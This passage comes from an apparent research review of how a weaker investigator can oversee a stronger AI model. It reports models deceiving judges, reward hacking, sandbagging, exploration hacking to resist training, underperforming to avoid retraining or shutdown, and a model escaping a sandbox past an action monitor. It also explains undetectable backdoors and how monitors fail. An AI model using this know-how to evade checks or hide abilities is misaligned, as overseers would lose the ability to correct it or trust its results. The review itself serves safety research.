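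The steep line in Backdoor Code is also weaker evidence about concealment than it seems, because it reflects stronger models' programming skill. To win, a model had to plant a fault that passed the program's ordinary tests, gave a wrong output on one chosen input and escaped the reviewer. Stronger models more often produced a fault that worked, but their working faults were no more likely to get past the reviewer than those of weaker models.

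The flat line for the escaping AI in Wargames may have a mundane cause too. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated each game and decided whether the AI had escaped. Strong and weak models tried similar strategies, and the line would also be flat if the narrator couldn't tell an excellent plan from a plausible one. In all four games, the researchers gave the evaders their role, so the results show how well models deceive on request.

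### Chains of overseers

If a trusted model is too weak to check a much stronger one directly, a developer might use a chain of models. The trusted model checks one that is slightly stronger, which then checks the next, until the chain reaches the model the developer wants to check. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. The gap is smaller at each step, but the method works only if every step succeeds.

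Suppose the final subject is 400 points ahead of the first overseer, and each point of general capability adds one point of skill on both sides. The table compares a task that favours neither side with one that gives the overseer a 300-point advantage when the two models are equally capable.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Overall success, even task | Success per step, favourable task | Overall success, favourable task |
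|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 200 | 6% | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 133 | 3% | 72% | 38% |
| 4 | 100 | 2% | 76% | 33% |

One intermediate model helps when the task favours the overseer, but further models make the result worse. On the even task, every added step lowers the overall chance of success. The overseer is always slightly weaker than the model it oversees, so on this task its chance of success at each step stays below 50% however small the gap, and each added step is another chance to fail.

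The same formula shows when an intermediate model is worth having. If *D* is the whole gap and *A* is the overseer's advantage on the task, two equal steps beat one when

10<sup>*D*/800</sup> × (1 − 10<sup>−*A*/400</sup>) > 2.

With no advantage, the bracket is zero, so the condition never holds. With an advantage of 300 points, it holds for gaps above about 309 points. Even with an enormous advantage, splitting a gap of less than about 241 points isn't worthwhile.

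On very favourable tasks, a chain can make up for a very large gap. With an advantage of 1,000 points and a gap of 1,500, a single step succeeds about 5% of the time and a chain of eight steps about 93%. The practical lesson is to look for checks that are much easier to carry out than to evade, because adding models can't make other checks work.

The fitted lines suggest that the way the best number of steps changes with the gap differs between real tasks. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where the overseer's skill rises faster than the evader's, the best number of steps grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, and a single step is best again at larger gaps.

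These calculations treat each step as independent and assume that a model that passes its check becomes an honest overseer. A scheming model that passed would investigate its own successor, and the later steps would provide very little assurance. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors build up or shrink.

### Talking a stronger model out of a refusal

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured the capability gap directly in more than 600 pairs of models. In each pair, an attacker tried to persuade a target to comply with harmful requests the target was supposed to refuse. Each of the 29 targets faced 50 requests. An attacker succeeded on a request if a separate judging model found that the target had complied in at least one of up to 25 attempts.

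Attackers' average success rose almost in a straight line with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test used to measure capability. Against any one target, success followed an S-shaped curve. It was high when the attacker was much more capable than the target and fell quickly once the target was more capable.

Their median curve implies that an attacker scoring 75% on MMLU-Pro succeeds on about 75% of requests against a target scoring 50%. If the two have equal scores, the attacker succeeds on about 31%. If the attacker scores 50% and the target 75%, it succeeds on about 6%. A curve the researchers fitted to one family of open models, Qwen2.5, predicted success against newer reasoning models from Google and OpenAI fairly well.

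Four early Llama models resisted far better than their capability scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. Some of them are known to refuse harmless requests too. Later Llama models returned to the general trend, so a developer's choices can greatly raise or lower a model's resistance at a given level of capability.

An investigator trying to draw out behaviour the subject has learned to withhold is in a similar position to these attackers, so the steep drop is a bad sign for it. But the targets resisted because their developers had trained them to refuse, not because they were trying to produce a false verdict. A refusal also shows that the attack has failed, while a good sandbagger may make a failed investigation look successful.

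The drop also applies only to attacks made through conversation. Further training can easily remove resistance that is hard to overcome by talking to a model. Panfilov and colleagues gave 22 open models further training to stop them from refusing to act as attackers, and this removed most of their refusals.

### One adviser or two

Researchers can compare honest and dishonest models by having a strong model argue for an answer that the researchers know is right or wrong. In *consultancy*, a single strong model argues for its answer while a weaker judge questions it and then decides. Usually the researchers assign the answer, choosing a wrong one half the time. A consultant with the right answer stands in for a cooperative subject, and one with the wrong answer for an adversarial subject. In *debate*, two strong models argue for opposite answers.

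In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Model judges got 48% right without help, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate. Human judges got 60%, 78% and 88%.

The researchers then made the strong models more persuasive by having them draft several arguments and having another model choose the most convincing one. Consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more from this than those arguing for right ones, and the judge became less accurate. In debates, the debater with the right answer gained more, and the judge became more accurate.

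As a lone adviser became more persuasive, the dishonest version benefited more than the honest one, which is some of the best evidence that dishonesty changes the effect of a gap. However, the experiment varied persuasiveness rather than general capability, and the judges were at a disadvantage mainly because they hadn't read the story. An opposing adviser who quotes the right passage can help a judge who lacks information a lot, but may be much less help to one who has all the information and can't follow the reasoning.

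*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine sets of questions, using judges of several strengths. Debate did better on every set. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

The same experiments included *open consultancy*, in which the strong model chooses its own answer. The judges were equally convinced whether the consultant's answer was right or wrong. In a matching form of debate, they did slightly worse than in consultancy when the strong model was right and much better when it was wrong. A consultant that chooses wrongly may be honestly mistaken, so even a cooperative subject can convince a weak judge of a wrong answer. Fabien Roger, who proposed the method in *Open consultancy* (2024), argued that developers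 could use it even with a model that might be scheming if they first trained that model to be as convincing as possible.

### Measuring what honesty is worth

A judge's accuracy can be a misleading measure of oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives the extreme case of a judge who believes whatever the strong model says. If the model is right 90% of the time, so is the judge, but the judge checks nothing, so the oversight would fail as soon as the model started to lie.

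They propose comparing how far the judge believes the same model when it argues for the true answer and when it argues for the false one:

score difference = log(belief in the true answer when the model argues for it) − log(belief in the false answer when the model argues for it).

If the judge gives a truthful model 0.8 and a lying model 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The credulous judge gives both models 1, so the difference is zero. This measure is useful for investigations because it shows how much a subject would gain or lose by lying.

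In a small trial with 100 arithmetic problems, only the strong models had a calculator. Debate favored the truth most. Consultancy did worse than having the judge ignore the strong model, and worse than showing the judge a single argument with no chance to ask questions. The second result suggests that the conversation itself made the judge easier to manipulate, though this explanation is tentative because the trial used one small judge model and simple problems. If it holds more widely, a weak investigator might do better to read a strong subject's answers than to discuss them with it.

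### Human judges and model judges

Later studies suggest that people benefit from debate more reliably than weak models do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific developments. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. Adding more model judges didn't significantly help. When groups of similar models discussed a case, an outnumbered model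 was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its version of debate, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and an equally strong critic says whether it agrees, so neither model has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, by roughly 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, and made no difference in the other two.

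The size of the capability gap didn't distinguish the successful pairings from the failed ones. The strong model solved 8.5 percentage points more of the problems than the judge in one successful pairing, and 8.7 points more in one of the failures. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the two failed pairings, judges did much less checking once a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one judge had verified the solution in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it could read a critic's opinion. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that whether a weak investigator checks claims for itself can matter more than a few points of capability.

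### Training against a weak judge

In the experiments described so far, the strong model didn't learn from the judge's mistakes, but a model in training can find out what its judge will accept. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a smaller, fixed model judged its answer correct. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself.

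With no opponent, the strong model's accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell, while the judge kept giving it higher scores because it had learned to convince the judge of wrong answers. When the researchers trained the same model as a critic too, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Rewarding the model for actually correct answers gave a peak of 77.3%.

The team also widened the gap by stopping the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The solver learned to fool this weakened judge sooner. Letting the solver reply to the critic recovered much of the lost accuracy.

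In some runs, the researchers also instructed the solver to give wrong answers, with both the standard and the weakened judge. This combined a larger gap with something like dishonest intent. The instruction made little difference to peak accuracy because training taught the solver to ignore it. When the solver faced the weakened judge alone, the instruction even delayed when the solver started fooling the judge, probably because the solver spent the first fifth of training learning to ignore the instruction.

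A critic instructed to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors despite training, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. Dishonesty therefore disappeared when correct answers were the easiest way to win, but persisted when misleading the judge could also win.

This is weak evidence about a scheming subject because the solver's bad intent came only from an instruction, and the reward discouraged it from the start. A schemer would have its own aims and could answer correctly throughout training to protect them. Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild and leave the study of models that have learned to be misaligned to future work.

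### Helpful and deceptive provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained deception more directly, using a set-up based on the interactive proofs described earlier. A large "prover" model writes solutions to school mathematics problems, and a small "verifier" model scores how convincing they are. The prover is rewarded for convincing solutions that are correct when it plays a "helpful" role and wrong when it plays a "sneaky" one. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the latest deceptive solutions.

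The deceptive prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. Its mistakes became subtler, while the helpful prover's solutions became easier to check. People given 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work more accurately as training went on. They became worse at judging the deceptive prover's work, although that comparison comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

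The researchers repeated the training with verifiers of different sizes, measured by the computing power used to train them. Training went much the same way with verifiers between about one thousandth and one sixtieth of the prover's size. With a verifier one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose work was hard to check. A verifier that small may be unable to follow even honest solutions.

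The size gap made little difference to the course of training, but it mattered a good deal when the researchers trained separate provers solely to deceive the finished verifiers. After the first round, none of these provers managed to fool a verifier one hundredth of their size within 8,000 training steps. Some could still fool a verifier one thousandth of their size several rounds later.

A verifier of the same size as the prover also failed to become harder to fool from one round to the next. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a deceptive prover can predict the mistakes of a model very similar to itself, but they can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused the poor results at either extreme of the size gap. If their suspicion is right, closing the gap by using a copy of the subject as the investigator could make deception easier.

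The researchers knew the right answer to every training problem, so they could tell these verifiers which solutions had been deceptive. Investigators usually lack this advantage, because nobody has a set of known answers about a new model's hidden aims.

### The comparison that would settle it

An experiment has to vary both the capability gap and the subjects' intent to show whether intent changes the effect of the gap. Suppose half of the subjects have a planted flaw. An investigator almost as capable as the subjects gives the right verdict on 90% of them when they cooperate and on 75% when the flawed ones try to pass as harmless. A much weaker investigator gives the right verdict on 80% when they cooperate. If it scores 65% when the flawed ones try to pass as harmless, the wider gap has lowered accuracy by 10 points in both conditions, and intent hasn't changed its effect. If it scores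 only 50%, it is doing no better than chance, and intent has increased the drop caused by the wider gap from 10 points to 25.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment with AI investigators examining other models. Khan and colleagues varied persuasiveness and honesty together, but their judges chose between answers to reading questions. Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's size and trained for real deception, but they didn't report each verifier's accuracy on helpful and deceptive solutions side by side. In the 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues varied the judge's strength and the solver's instructions, but training soon erased the effect of the instructions. *AuditBench* examined subjects trained to hide planted flaws, but with a single investigator stronger than most of them.

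A convincing version would use the same subjects and flaws in both conditions, and train the adversarial subjects against the investigators they will face. It would also need investigators across a wide range of strengths, including some far weaker than the subjects. If the results follow an S-shaped curve, as they did in the red-teaming study, a few closely matched pairs could miss the steep part.

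The experiment would need about 800 independent investigations in each of the four conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in how much the gap lowers the success rate. That is feasible, since *AuditBench* ran slightly more for each set of tools. Finding a large and varied set of models to investigate would be harder, but hundreds of investigations of the same few models would mostly measure the peculiarities of those models.

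## What the investigator controls

A developer who investigates a stronger model can train copies of it, read or alter its weights and activations, and reset it and repeat a question as often as the budget allows. These powers can make up for some of the capability gap, but a model determined to resist can weaken each of them. Some also depend on how developers currently build models.

### Training on the subject's own attempts

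Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model produces during training. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts a task several times, and the training algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) ÷ spread of the group's scores.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt in a group earns the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task.

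A subject can therefore protect a hidden skill by almost never using it. If it uses the skill in 1 attempt in 1,000, a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of including a success (1 − 0.999<sup>16</sup>), compared with 56% if it uses the skill in 1 attempt in 20. Even 1 in 1,000 is risky for the subject in a long training run, because about 16 of every 1,000 groups would include a success, and each success makes the next more likely. At 1 in a million, there would be only a 1.6% chance of a success anywhere in 1,000 groups.

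*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines exploration hacking as a model strategically altering what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the result. Under the formal definition, on some training tasks the model almost never produces the attempts that the developer wants to reinforce, but it can produce them when given a similar prompt or after a small change to its weights.

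If a model holds back completely during training, its score stays flat and the run looks like a failure. A model could instead earn high scores while avoiding the behaviour the developer wanted to encourage, which would be harder to notice because the scores would rise as expected.

Exploration hacking requires five abilities, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. The model recognises that it is in training and that its scores will change it.
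2. It tends to think strategically about its situation.
3. It can work out a strategy that would succeed.
4. It acts on that strategy consistently.
5. It keeps the strategy up while training pushes against it.

### Models that resisted training

To study the fifth ability, Jang and colleagues made Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, underperform, and then tried to recover its skills with reinforcement learning. On KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors, a version they had only instructed to underperform returned to its normal level within 100 training steps, while a version they had trained to underperform stayed well below that level for more than 500.

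The choice of strategy mattered more than how reliably the model followed it. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, one model tried to answer wrongly and another tried to pick the shortest option. Training raised the first model's accuracy from 25%, the level expected from guessing, to more than 50%. The second model didn't improve, even though it followed its strategy only about 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the first.

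Jang and colleagues argue that a fixed rule produces the same answer each time, so all the attempts in a group earn the same score. This explanation may be incomplete. If the model had broken its rule at random in 20% of attempts, fewer than 3% of groups of 16 would have followed the rule in every attempt. The exceptions may instead have been concentrated in particular questions.

The researchers also trained models to hold back only when they saw a sign of testing. For one model, the sign was a line of code that loads Inspect, the AI Security Institute's testing software. When the line was present, the model wrote programs that ran but contained logical errors, and the share of tests they passed fell from about 65% to about 20%. Reinforcement learning failed to restore the skill in a version that had received 180 steps of training to hold back, but it doubled or tripled the score of a version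 that had received 40.

When biology questions were marked as an evaluation, another model held back by entering vague terms into its search tool. After reinforcement learning that rewarded accuracy and tool use, the model used the tool more often, and its accuracy rose on unmarked questions but fell on marked ones.

The conditional models learned to resist from examples written by larger Qwen models that were instructed to underperform, rather than working out how to resist by themselves. The study used one training method and one family of models, and other methods might recover more. An investigator can also make resistance harder by scoring tasks in finer detail. If a program is scored on ten tests instead of a single pass or fail, different attempts tend to fail different tests, which gives the algorithm differences to learn from.

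A language model reading the results could detect the resistance. Jang and colleagues showed GPT-5-mini each program with a short justification and asked how suspicious it looked. GPT-5-mini reliably distinguished the conditional coding model from smaller Qwen models that scored poorly because they were less capable, and did only slightly worse with vaguer instructions. However, GPT-5-mini was probably not weaker than its subject. The subject also reasoned openly about underperforming, so a monitor that could read its reasoning could easily catch it.

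### What frontier models did when they learned about training

Jang and colleagues told frontier models, in increasing detail, about a supposed training run in which showing a dangerous skill would lead to retraining or shutdown. With the least information, most models answered honestly, refused, or gave wrong answers to avoid spreading hazardous knowledge. With a full explanation and a suggested strategy, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by about 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. Even then, most models that underperformed did so for reasons other than avoiding changes from training.

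In another version, 12 models had to find the information in files while taking a virology test. A judging model classified 23.3% of runs as exploration hacking when the files contained everything, and 17.9% when they contained the least information. With 240 runs in each condition, chance could explain that difference. Many models considered the consequences of their scores but didn't deliberately underperform, so Jang and colleagues conclude that the models lacked the ability to act on a strategy rather than the ability to devise one.

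That finding may be out of date, because newer models have replaced those in the study. It also depends on the models' written reasoning, from which the judge inferred their motives.

### Where correct examples come from

A developer can avoid the exploration problem by training on correct examples. Supervised training makes the words of an example more likely even if the subject would never have written them, so the subject can't avoid learning by declining to try.

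Training on examples worked quickly on the resistant models. After 10 steps on examples of proper tool use, the biology model's accuracy on marked questions rose from 80% to 98%, matching what reinforcement learning had achieved in an ordinary model. The coding model recovered its full skill in about 100 steps, even in the version that had resisted reinforcement learning. In the auditing game, a single demonstration had a similar effect, but a stronger model supplied it.

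A weaker investigator often can't write such examples itself, but the coding experiment suggests a way around this. The researchers took examples from Qwen3-4B, a model less than a third of the subject's size, and kept only those that performed well. The subject still recovered to its own normal level.

This method works when the investigator can check an answer more easily than it can produce one. If a weak model solves a programming problem in one out of 50 attempts on average, and a set of tests identifies correct solutions, 150 attempts give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the weak model can never solve the problem, the investigator may still be able to use a solution published by a person, or the subject's own solutions to similar problems from ordinary use.

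There may be no test for a research plan or an argument that a system is safe. The weak model could write 150 plans and have no way to tell which was best. Training the subject on poor plans could even teach it to perform at the weak model's level, which is how researchers often make sandbagging models. For some dangerous skills, checking an answer would mean carrying out the dangerous act.

Jang and colleagues suggest using examples from weaker trusted models or from easier tasks, but leave most of this to future work. An investigator could, for instance, train the subject on small research problems with known answers and hope that it also stops holding back on large ones. This may not work, because in the auditing game a model that sandbagged only on hacking didn't improve at hacking when it trained on other tasks.

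As with other kinds of elicitation, recovering a skill doesn't show why it was missing. In the frontier tests, a model that answered a virology question wrongly to protect the public could have received the same score as one that did so to avoid retraining.

### Reading the subject's internals

A probe multiplies each of the subject's internal activations by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A high total suggests, for example, that the subject is being dishonest. This doesn't require understanding the subject's reasoning, so an investigator with suitable examples for setting the weights can use a probe on a much stronger model.

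Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that testers need such access because models increasingly recognise tests and adapt their answers. Another reason is that some models can control their written reasoning. OpenAI asked its models to change how they wrote their reasoning. In reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. OpenAI is therefore also looking into monitoring activations.

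Choosing a threshold is difficult because an investigator with one new model has to guess how high a harmless model's readings would be. Researchers who study a model organism can compare its readings with those of an honest version. A probe may also respond to something that merely accompanies dishonesty, as the collusion probes did when they responded to the presence of an instruction.

An *activation-reading model* is a second language model that describes activations in words. Its description could raise a possibility the investigator hadn't considered, whereas a probe measures only what its designer chose. But a fluent description can be wrong, and the investigator may have no independent way to check it. In Donnelly and colleagues' tests of evaluation awareness, these models were about as unreliable as probes.

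### Disturbing the weights

An investigator can also look for sandbagging by making small random changes to the subject's weights. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) is based on the idea that such changes should rarely make a model much better at a test. If its score does rise a lot, the changes may have broken a mechanism that was holding it down.

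For each model, Tice and colleagues tried 100 levels of noise, with five different random patterns, and calculated

improvement ratio = best score with noise ÷ score without noise.

The method needs a test with known answers and permission to alter the weights, but not demonstrations or knowledge of how the subject hides its ability. The table compares the same model with and without sandbagging.

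| Model | Test | Ratio when performing normally | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek 7B, with a password lock | School mathematics | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | School science | 1.03 | 1.97 |
| Llama 3 8B | Hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral Large | School mathematics | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Noise significantly raised the scores of sandbagging models in all 17 combinations of model and test analysed. A simple classifier using only the ratios was about 96% accurate on models it hadn't been trained on.

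The largest ratios probably overstate how well the method works. A ratio above 10 means that Phi-3-medium scored below 10% at first, far less than the 25% it would get by guessing among four options. Noise that only made it guess at random would have more than doubled its score. A careful sandbagger that imitates a weaker model wouldn't start so low.

Sandbagging models also have more room to improve. A model that already answers 93% of questions correctly can't have a ratio above about 1.08, the ratio Mistral Large had when performing normally. A harmless model that is actually weak would be a fairer comparison. In the auditing game, where the sandbaggers imitated a weaker model, noise raised their scores only slightly more on the tests where they held back than on the others.

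Mistral Large is the most interesting case because nobody told it to underperform. Its instructions asked for its best work, but the researchers also had it read a developer's note saying that it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It answered 66.6% of 30 problems correctly and wrote that a correct answer might jeopardise its deployment. Two versions with added noise answered all 30 correctly and didn't mention the note in their reasoning.

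The perfect score is unlikely to be luck. A model with a two-thirds chance of solving each problem would solve all 30 about five times in a million, so the chance of at least one perfect score among 500 noisy versions is less than 1%.

Jang and colleagues found a similar effect in their conditional coding model. As they added more noise, its ordinary performance steadily declined, while its suppressed performance first improved and then collapsed. They added the noise only to the model's adapter, a small set of extra weights used for fine-tuning, which may have made the planted behaviour easier to disrupt. A subject that learned to hold back during its original training would have no separate adapter to disturb.

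Noise is least likely to reveal sandbagging on the hardest tasks. A long hacking exercise may depend on many fragile steps, and noise could ruin one of them before it disrupts the sandbagging. If the score doesn't rise, the investigator can't tell whether the noise ruined a necessary step or the model wasn't sandbagging.

### Flaws that no efficient examiner can find

Cryptography limits what inspection can guarantee. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to leave a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets it get any loan approved by slightly changing the application.

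Their first construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks for a valid signature in small details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount. If it finds one, it gives the answer the key holder wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that unless an efficient examiner can forge signatures, they cannot find any input on which the two versions differ by querying the model alone. This result applies to any model that sorts inputs into classes.

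The other construction hides the backdoor from an examiner who can see every weight and all the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure but tampers with the random numbers it uses. The proof covers only two simple types of model, random networks with a single hidden layer and models built on random Fourier features. It assumes that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution, and most cryptographers expect assumptions of this kind to hold.

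Some of the remedies discussed above have limits here. Further training may not remove the signature-based backdoor, which can be built to survive it. Adding noise to the inputs can disable a backdoor, but only if the examiner knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. The bank could instead supply the random numbers and require proof that the company followed the procedure, but this wouldn't help if the company also designed the procedure.

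These theorems rule out any inspection method guaranteed to find every flaw in every model. A clean result therefore can't prove that a model from an untrusted source is safe. Closing the capability gap wouldn't change this unless the examiner could then break the cryptography.

The theorems show that a skilled attacker can build such flaws, but not that ordinary training produces them. There is no evident reason why training would arrive at a signature scheme by accident. The proof that a backdoor can survive full inspection also doesn't cover large language models. An undetectable backdoor leaves behaviour unchanged on almost every input, whereas a model that underperforms throughout a long test behaves differently from its honest version on many inputs.

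A scheming subject would also find it hard to use the signature method without help, because someone outside the model must keep the key and sign the inputs. The danger is greater if AI agents train their own successors, since an agent could then be in the dishonest company's position.

### Removing a flaw without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how an examiner might remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as a person can wash off germs without seeing them.

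Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers on a circle, as a clock does, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y* without knowing which inputs are faulty, the examiner picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two answers, which cancels out *u*. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, and the most common final answer after 101 repetitions, each with a new *u*, is right about 99% of the time.

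A backdoor depends on the attacker choosing the input. Randomizing the requests removes that choice, so the program's good average performance is enough to protect the input the attacker cares about. The examiner only needs to query the program and could be far less capable than whoever built it.

This method relies on the structure of addition, which lets the examiner disguise one question as several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for tasks whose true answers lie close to certain simple functions, including linear and polynomial functions and shallow decision trees. They also showed that no such method works without assumptions about the task. They call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice.

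No known formula of this kind disguises the question of whether a research plan is sound. Investigators can reword a question or split it into parts, but a capable model may recognise the original, and the answers to the parts may not combine into a reliable answer to the whole. The theorem also assumes that the model is accurate on most inputs, so it offers no protection against a model that underperforms across an entire field.

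### Asking again

A developer can reset most current models to the same starting point, which leaves the subject with no memory of earlier attempts to examine it. The investigator, however, learns from each attempt. The developer can also hide the investigator's identity from the subject.

If each independent check exposes the subject with probability 0.05, the chance that at least one of 60 does so is

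1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 95%.

A weak investigator that usually fails could become reliable by repeating its checks. This assumes that every subject has the same chance of slipping up each time. If all copies of a subject follow the same policy, a policy that passes the first check may pass them all.

The table shows three groups of concealing subjects. In each group a single check catches 5% of subjects on average.

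| How the subjects differ | Caught by 1 check | Caught by 60 checks | Caught by 600 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every subject slips in one check out of 20 | 5% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| Half slip in one check out of 10, and half never slip | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| One subject in 20 always slips, and the rest never do | 5% | 5% | 5% |

To learn which row applies, an investigator would have to check the same model organisms many times and see whether later checks catch any that earlier ones missed. It can't tell just from having caught 5% of subjects on the first attempt.

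One example of a shared policy is to pick the shortest answer. Repeating a question tells the investigator little, because the model usually gives the same answer, but asking different questions exposes the pattern. On 20 questions with four options each, a model that followed the rule 80% of the time would pick the shortest option about 16 times. A model guessing at random would pick it 16 or more times in fewer than one in a million such tests. A strategy that resists training can therefore be easy to detect statistically, but only if someone thinks to compare the lengths of the answers.

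Varying the conditions can help in the same way. The conditional coding model passed about 20% of its tests when the line that loads Inspect was present and 65% when it was absent. Fifty programs of each kind would be enough to show a difference that large clearly. An investigator that never removed the line could test thousands of programs and find only that the model programs poorly.

### Which advantages may not last

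*Loss of Oversight*, the AI Security Institute report led by Taylor and published in May 2026, examines which sources of evidence developers can expect to keep. Its 25 interviewees came from AI companies, government, charities and universities. The report identifies more than 20 ways oversight could deteriorate. Its ratings of likelihood and severity apply to the period before AI fully automates AI research, not to systems far beyond human ability.

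The AI Security Institute says that existing techniques largely work well on today's models. Taylor adds in a personal comment that investigators can usually find hidden goals when the model knows it has them. Flaws that a model doesn't know about, such as isolated backdoors, are usually much harder to find.

The report lists readable reasoning and models' limited ability to recognise and game tests among the advantages likely to erode. Resetting a model could also become less useful if the way models store memories changes. Most current systems keep memories as text, which an investigator can read and delete. Future ones might store them as numbers that people can't interpret, or keep changing their weights between sessions. The copy under investigation could then differ from the copy at work, and a reset might remove the experience that caused a problem.

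The report considers methods that read a model's internals immature. Developers have begun to use simple probes in some products, but more advanced methods remain experimental. Training models to be honest or to confess is also at an early stage, though many of the experts thought it could become a central part of oversight with enough effort.

Taylor and colleagues recommend keeping some of the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that investigators can use them as an independent check. These sources should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the ones developers train on. Taylor also wants more research into which monitoring methods tend to fail together.

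The experts disagreed about whether models will move to *latent reasoning*, in which a model thinks entirely in internal states instead of writing out its thoughts. Investigators would then lose the written reasoning, one of their best sources of evidence, and depend more on the immature methods. The experts also disagreed about how much models will think in concepts that people don't have, which would make activations harder to interpret even with full access.

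Another dispute is whether watching actions, with safeguards such as blocking suspicious ones, is enough to prevent harm. The Institute's December 2026 tests give some reason for doubt. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, tried to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only its actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its real attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

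The experts also disagreed about *honeypots*, tests that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems safe to do so. A model may pass because it recognised the test, so the dispute affects how much a pass should count towards releasing it.

Finally, they disagreed about whether training a model to support oversight will carry over to real use. A model could answer honestly when it recognises training and behave differently elsewhere. Similarly, Jang and colleagues' biology model became more accurate on ordinary questions and less accurate on those marked as an evaluation. The researchers had taught it to make that distinction, and they found no frontier model that would sustain such a policy on its own.
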